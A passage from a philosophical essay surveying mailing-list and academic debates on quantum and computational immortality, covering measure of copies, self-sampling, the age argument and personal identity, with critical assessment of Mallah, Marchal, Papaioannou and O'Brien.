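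The driver's case has a fairly good answer, because the crash interrupts a complete mind and the dovetailer runs programs that continue that mind with every memory in place. The answer is weaker for a patient in the last stages of dementia. A program that continues exactly from this patient's state starts with almost no memories, and nothing in that state determines whose life the program should go back to.

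Turchin is more hopeful about such cases. He distinguishes the chain of a person's memories from the chain of their experiences, and he expects the two to rejoin because in some timeline the patient regains the lost memories. He compares this to waking from a bizarre dream and remembering who you are. But the dovetailer also gives the patient somebody else's memories in other timelines, and Turchin does not explain why those recoveries would be less genuine.

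Marchal told Meeker that he was "*precisely* right" about the missing "you". He did not think this harmed comp, which only requires some substitution level at which a person survives the operation and notices nothing. He said his thought experiments depend on what the copies write in their diaries, not on any theory of identity. That approach works for the traveller in Washington or Moscow, who arrives with a full memory of the journey, but it doesn't settle the cases of the lizard or the cheeseburger, because comp as Marchal defined it does not specify how much a person can forget and still survive.

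His other reply was that there may be only one person, a universal person common to all of us, who keeps forgetting who he is. Identifying with that person would be like accepting a computer with eight kilobytes of memory as your new brain, which would make you a very amnesic version of yourself. Anyone who can do this is "obviously immortal", Marchal wrote, because such simple systems are everywhere in arithmetic. But this changes the meaning of "survival". The driver wanted to know whether that same driver would wake up in hospital, and learns only that somebody, somewhere, will be conscious. If that counts as survival, it doesn't depend on computationalism.

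David Nyman, who was sympathetic to the idea, asked how one person could be the subject of every experience at once. He preferred an image from the astronomer Fred Hoyle, in which moments of experience sit in pigeonholes and a beam of light picks out one at a time. Marchal thought the beam was unnecessary because each machine has access only to its own memory, so each moment seems to be the only one, just as the copy in Moscow knows nothing of Washington. Nyman thought this explained why every moment seems special but not why he was experiencing this particular one. After several days of discussion, neither had persuaded the other.

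### Multiverse immortality

Turchin treats quantum immortality as one case of what he calls multiverse immortality, which does not depend on quantum mechanics. He defines immortality as the condition that every observer moment has a next one. His argument assumes a universe so large and varied that whenever someone dies, a copy of them lives through the same moment elsewhere. It also assumes that any exact copy of a person is that person.

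The copy might be in another quantum branch, in a distant region of an infinite space, or in a later repetition of history that ends differently. Such copies are possible because a mind contains a finite amount of information. Turchin cites an estimate of about 2.5 gigabytes for a person's conscious memories, and any pattern of that size will recur in a large enough universe.

Comp immortality shares the copy-friendly view but does not need the large universe. Turchin concludes that a copy-friendly view gives no immortality if the visible universe is all that exists, because there are no copies. Marchal would disagree, since he thinks the computations exist in arithmetic however small the universe is. Turchin sets such theories aside and assumes an objective world with laws that do not depend on observers. The theory he mentions that is closest to comp is "dust theory", which he credits to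 the novelist Greg Egan. In it, moments of experience are scattered through random dust and belong together only because they resemble one another.

Turchin also considers people who think that survival requires causal continuity, with each state of mind causing the next. They can accept quantum immortality, because the surviving branch develops from the person's present state, but not survival as a copy in a distant region, because nothing here caused the copy. Comp immortality has the same problem, because the dovetailer never receives a scan of the person, whereas Marchal's copying machines all transmit one from one place to another. A patient might agree to the artificial brain because the surgeon copies the old brain's state into it, and still deny that an unconnected program that happens to reach the same state is the patient.

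## Should a person expect to die if most of their copies die?

On 16 November 1998 James Higgo asked the everything-list whether many-worlds implies immortality. Mallah said it does not. He said you survive in some worlds, but the total measure of your copies is multiplied by what you would normally call your chance of survival. He compared this to a case where there are 100 copies of you and he kills 50 of them, which in his view gives you a 50 per cent chance of dying.

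Hal Finney, another early member, replied that if the 100 copies are identical, you are still alive, because there was only ever one consciousness, running in parallel on 100 brains. He imagined a conscious AI program running in lockstep on 100 computers, and thought the AI would feel nothing if someone shut down 50 of them.

Finney then imagined wiring the computers together, connecting every point in each circuit to the matching point in the other 99. Now there seems to be one computer with a lot of spare parts, and removing half of it only leaves fewer spares. Some people might think that the shutdown matters only when the computers are separate. In response, Finney replaced the wires with variable resistors, which can gradually turn one case into the other. He found it unreasonable that one consciousness should split into many at some exact resistance.

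The resistors are a problem for anyone who counts minds in whole numbers, as Mallah's 2007 rule about independent implementations seems to do, but less so if the amount of consciousness can vary smoothly. Mallah could also agree that the AI feels nothing. When Papaioannou asked him in 2009 whether a person with less measure should feel "more thinly spread", he answered that measure affects how common an observation is but not what it feels like.

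Finney's view also makes it harder to explain the Born rule, the rule in quantum mechanics that an outcome's probability is proportional to the square of its amplitude, a number attached to each branch. Mallah explains the rule by saying that more consciousness sees the high-amplitude outcomes. When Meeker took a position like Finney's in 2009, Mallah asked him how else he would explain it. Meeker replied that physicists rescale the amplitudes after each measurement, which describes how they use the rule but doesn't answer Mallah's question of why it works.

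### Is death one of the outcomes?

In Papaioannou's 2005 thought experiment, a coin toss kills him in one branch, and his probability of survival could be 1/2, 1 or 0. Marchal defended 1, but Papaioannou preferred 0. He thought every experience is momentary and every branch a dead end, and that the moments merely fall into an order that creates an illusion of continuing.

Marchal answered with the example of the doctor who offers you an artificial brain. If the doctor says that your probability of dying is 1, you refuse. But if the doctor then adds that it is 1 for everybody in all circumstances, you have learned nothing about the operation. You wanted to know whether the "illusion" would last as it does after any other successful operation. Papaioannou thought this well put, and added that a cinema audience watches still images but cares that they seem to move.

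That leaves 1/2 and 1, and the choice depends on whether death counts as an outcome. Suppose that 50 of your 100 copies die, 40 wake in a red room and 10 wake in a blue one. If you count the deaths, the chances are 50 per cent for death, 40 for red and 10 for blue. If you count only continuations, they are 80 per cent for red and 20 for blue. The calculations differ only in whether you divide by all 100 copies or by the 50 that survive.

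Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, tried to explain why people leave out the deaths. He defined the "effective probability" of an outcome as the measure (amount of consciousness) of the observers who see it, divided by the total measure. The total normally stays constant as branches split, so people get used to treating probability and measure as the same thing. But it falls when some branches end in death. If one result of a coin toss kills the person, everyone who exists afterwards is a survivor, so the effective probability of being a survivor is 1, even though the total measure has halved.

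According to Mallah, a believer in quantum immortality has to think that consciousness randomly follows one branch, and that only branches that continue are possible choices. He considers the first belief a useful fiction for making decisions and the second a mistake. To show this, he supposes that the unlucky copies take several minutes to die. During those minutes some copies are unharmed and others are dying, and it should be obvious that the experiment was a bad idea. The deaths don't benefit the unharmed copies, because consciousness can't jump into them from the dead ones. If the deaths are instantaneous, the survivors are left in the same physical state, so the result is no better.

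I find no gap in this as an argument that the experiment is bad.

The argument is weaker when applied to what a person should expect, at least against Marchal, whose view doesn't require consciousness to jump from one copy to another. If comp immortality is true, a dying copy has continuations of its own.

### Two computers and a clock

List members distinguished two ways of reasoning about measure. In absolute self-sampling, you reason as if your present observer moment were drawn from all observer moments, in proportion to their measure. In relative self-sampling, you consider only the moments that could follow the one you are in.

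Papaioannou devised a thought experiment that separates them, in a thread about Mallah's paper that began with Standish (2009), *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*. You live in a virtual reality with a clock. Two computers identically run the minute from 5:00 to 5:01, called A. An operator then switches both off, carries the saved data to a third computer, and runs the minute from 5:01 to 5:02, called B. Papaioannou thought that when you see the clock at 5:00, you should be certain that you will experience B.

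Mallah replied that A has twice the measure of B. Suppose you haven't looked at the clock and know only that it is close to 5:01. The computers run three minutes of experience in total, and two of them are A, so by his reasoning the probability that you are in A is 2/3. Papaioannou answered that he does look at the clock. Once he knows he is in A, he expects B next, and he would still expect it if A had 10¹⁰⁰ times the measure of B. He argued that having more copies of the earlier minute can't keep him stuck at 5:01.

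Both answers are right, because the bet is about what time it is now and Papaioannou's prediction is about what happens next. Jesse Mazer had already called these two quantities the "probability-of-being" and the "probability-of-becoming" in February 2004. Youness Ayaita later argued that each question needs its own measure. Someone who asks "What will I experience next?" should consider only moments that include a memory of asking, but someone who wakes from an accident with no memory and asks "Who am I?" has to consider everyone who wakes in that condition.

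Mazer hoped a single theory would supply both quantities. In June 2005 Mazer compared observer moments to tanks that pump water into one another. The amount of water in a tank is the moment's absolute measure, and the rates at which it pumps water into other tanks give the chances of what comes next. Standish agreed that both measures could exist, but thought the two sampling principles were still incompatible, since each requires drawing your present moment from a different measure.

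In Mazer's tank model, however, a molecule that leaves one tank always arrives in another, so the model assumes that experience continues. Relative self-sampling has the same limitation when people use it to rank possible next moments without considering whether there will be one. Mazer recognized this in 2009, when he wrote that the dispute is over whether a mind is certain to have a next moment whenever a suitable brain state exists somewhere, or whether its experience might just end.

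Papaioannou and Mallah reached the same point with another example, in which someone makes extra copies of you today and switches them off when you go to sleep. Mallah said you can't know this evening whether you are an extra copy or the original, so you will probably not be around tomorrow. Papaioannou replied that if he is an extra copy and the original wakes up, he has survived. Comp as Marchal uses it supports Papaioannou's view, since the traveller from Brussels also survives as a copy after the machine destroys his body.

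### The age argument

If people never stop having experiences, it seems odd that you are not extremely old. Mallah made this argument on the list in April 1999, when he wrote that immortality for the average observer would disprove many-worlds, because our ages look like those of ordinary mortals. His 2009 paper gives the full version. Let N be the measure of all experiences within normal lifespans and L the measure of all later ones. The effective probability of finding yourself within a normal lifespan is then

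N / (N + L)

The probability of finding yourself within a normal lifespan is zero if people live forever with undiminished measure, and 1 if nobody outlives a normal lifespan. You find yourself within one, so Mallah concludes that there is no infinite afterlife of this kind.

But L can be finite even if some copies survive to every age. Suppose (the example is not Mallah's) that the measure of survivors halves every year after age 100. All the later years together then have only about 1.44 times the measure of a single year at the age-100 level. Mallah accepts that there is an endless tail like this. He told Quentin Anciaux, another member, that the measure of 1,000-year-olds is tiny but not zero, and that Anciaux might as well forget about it. Anciaux answered that a next moment has to exist, however small its measure, and that this is all quantum immortality requires.

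The age argument therefore counts only against living forever with the same measure, and doesn't show that any moment is your last. Even this conclusion requires treating your present age as a random draw from your whole life. Papaioannou denied that you may do this, because everyone who reaches 1,000 has to be 30 first. An immortal who woke without knowing the date should bet on being old, just as someone who hasn't seen the clock should bet on A. The two sides disagree about whether a person who knows their age can still use it as evidence in this way.

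Mallah's paper also discusses Tegmark, who believes in quantum suicide but not in quantum immortality. Tegmark admitted that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet". He thought it failed because people usually lose self-awareness gradually as they die. Mallah replied that a fading mind in one branch has no effect on the fully conscious copies in other branches. In his view, we are mortal because the measure of those conscious copies shrinks.

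### Infants and forgetful immortals

Standish objected that if measure falls with age, the youngest moments have the most of it, so Mallah's reasoning predicts that we should all be newborns. Mallah replied that if roughly 10 per cent of people die between the ages of 4 and 30, then 30-year-olds have about nine tenths of the measure of 4-year-olds, and you can't infer anything from so small a difference. Adulthood also lasts longer than childhood, so you are more likely to be an adult.

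Mallah thought Standish had also confused one version of a person with all of them. As a child grows up, she might split into N versions with different experiences. Each has 1/N of her original measure, but together they have all of it. On 10 February 2009 Standish conceded that measure might decline too slowly over the first 80 years for his objection to work, and that the objection "may be overegged". He kept his main objection, that the age argument depends on absolute self-sampling.

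When the argument came up again in September 2019, Bruce Kellett pointed out that someone who lives to 1,000 spends more years between 100 and 1,000 than before 100. He also thought that if quantum immortality were true, a few of the many people born in the last 500 years should still be alive in our branch. The second point is wrong, because quantum immortality gives outside observers no reason to expect more survivors than usual. Meeker's version avoids this mistake, because he said that each of us should find *ourselves* much older than the oldest people we know.

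Jason Resch replied that Kellett's arithmetic gives every year of an endless life the same weight, although measure falls as a person ages. He added that many-worlds doesn't guarantee that memories last, and that a person would need an infinitely large brain to know they had lived for infinitely many years. Meeker answered that he only needs to remember his birthday to know his age. Marchal said that an immortal's age would soon become too large to name, after which the immortal would always be the same age. But the age argument doesn't depend on ages that large, since an age of 50,000 is easy to remember and nobody seems to have reached it.

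Forgetting helps more if it removes a whole life. Mazer had suggested "immortality with amnesia" in 2005. As you approach death, your experiences might become simpler, then grow more complex again as those of a different person who remembers nothing of you. A person who thinks she is 30 could then be any age, which answers the age argument. But this makes survival much less like what most people want, as Meeker's objections about identity suggest. And if Ayaita is right that your next moment must include a memory of the present one, none of the new person's moments can be your next moment.

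### Does comp escape the measure objection?

Mallah thought his arguments from measure and age should apply whether reality is physical, mathematical or partly mental. Marchal replied that the paper "obviously" left out the universal dovetailer argument. Mallah called that argument "crackpot" but put off criticising it because he wanted to improve his paper first. In 2000 he had argued against Marchal's count of endless computations, but the 2009 paper was about many-worlds.

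In many-worlds, Mallah can calculate how much measure a person loses because the Born rule assigns a definite weight to the branches where they die. Comp has no agreed rule of this kind. The dovetailer reaches the driver's state infinitely often before the crash and infinitely often afterwards, so counting alone doesn't show whether the driver's measure has fallen. George Levy raised a similar problem in the 2009 thread when he suggested that if measure is infinite to begin with, its rise or fall may be moot. Mallah answered that one can compare densities, just as Hubble could say that the universe is expanding even if it is infinite. This works for galaxies because they have positions in space, but computations can be compared this way only after someone chooses how to weight them.

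So comp avoids Mallah's figures only because nobody has worked out the figures for comp. If the right rule makes a person's measure shrink with age, comp immortality will have the same thin tail that Mallah finds in many-worlds. If measure stays constant, the age argument applies in full, unless Marchal can justify rejecting absolute self-sampling. He told Mallah that relative self-sampling had won on the list, but that doesn't show it is correct.

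Marchal couldn't simply adopt Finney's answer either, because in the same thread he leaned towards counting two computations that never differ as separate, though he was unsure. If they are separate, the number of copies affects which experience a person should expect next, but for Marchal it still doesn't affect whether there will be one.

### Expecting to survive and caring about the dead

Philosophers still disagree about the quantum version. Papineau argued in 2003 that the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many-worlds, has no "death-defying implication". The physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace also reject quantum immortality. In a 2025 paper accepted by *Synthese*, Mark William O'Brien argues that they can reject it only by accepting other commitments they would probably dislike.

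One dispute is whether surviving quantum suicide would be evidence for many-worlds. Mallah imagines 10 billion people, 200 of whom try it. About 100 survive whether there is one world or many, so being a survivor isn't evidence for either theory. He makes an exception for someone who is the only observer that ever exists and survives many times, since in a single world there would probably be nobody left.

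O'Brien compares Papineau's argument about "I survived" to an objection by the philosopher Roger White. Some people explain why our universe has the right physical constants for life by supposing that there are many universes with different constants. White objects that having many universes makes it likely that *some* universe suits life, but no likelier that *this* one does. O'Brien thinks that either both arguments succeed or both fail, which is awkward for Papineau, Carroll and Wallace, who have all shown sympathy for the many-universes explanation.

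O'Brien distinguishes what you should expect to happen from which futures you should expect to find yourself in. Deaths matter only to the first question. Your income in a childless future is similarly irrelevant when you ask what kind of home you could give a child. You can ask both questions without changing the Born rule. The remaining question is whether it is rational to care only about the futures you will experience, and Wallace admits he has no conclusive argument against doing so.

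Mallah also says that no set of desires is correct or incorrect, but he reports that every believer he had questioned actually wanted more measure and had confused it with probability. Papaioannou seems to be a counterexample, because he said he wouldn't worry about losing copies that were perfectly synchronized with him, provided one survived. Most people also care about those they would leave behind. Mallah wrote partly because he feared that believers would act on the idea and die.

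O'Brien tries to settle the disagreement with a story. Physicists discover that the world's fusion reactors should have destroyed everything within minutes, yet the reactors have been running for over twenty years. People conclude that many-worlds is true and that they exist only in the rare branches that survived. O'Brien expects that most of them would eventually stop being afraid and come to expect survival. O'Brien may be right about how they would feel, but the story describes only the survivors, and people who had been lucky for twenty years in a single world would probably feel safe too.

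Those who reject quantum immortality have another option, which O'Brien takes from David Lewis. On this view, two people with identical experiences exist before the coin toss, and only one of them has a future afterwards. You don't know which one you are, so even odds of surviving make sense. Someone who believes this could apparently still say yes to the doctor, since an operation that produces one working brain leaves nobody without a future. Marchal's claim that comp rules out even odds therefore needs the further premise that two people can't share exactly the same state of mind.
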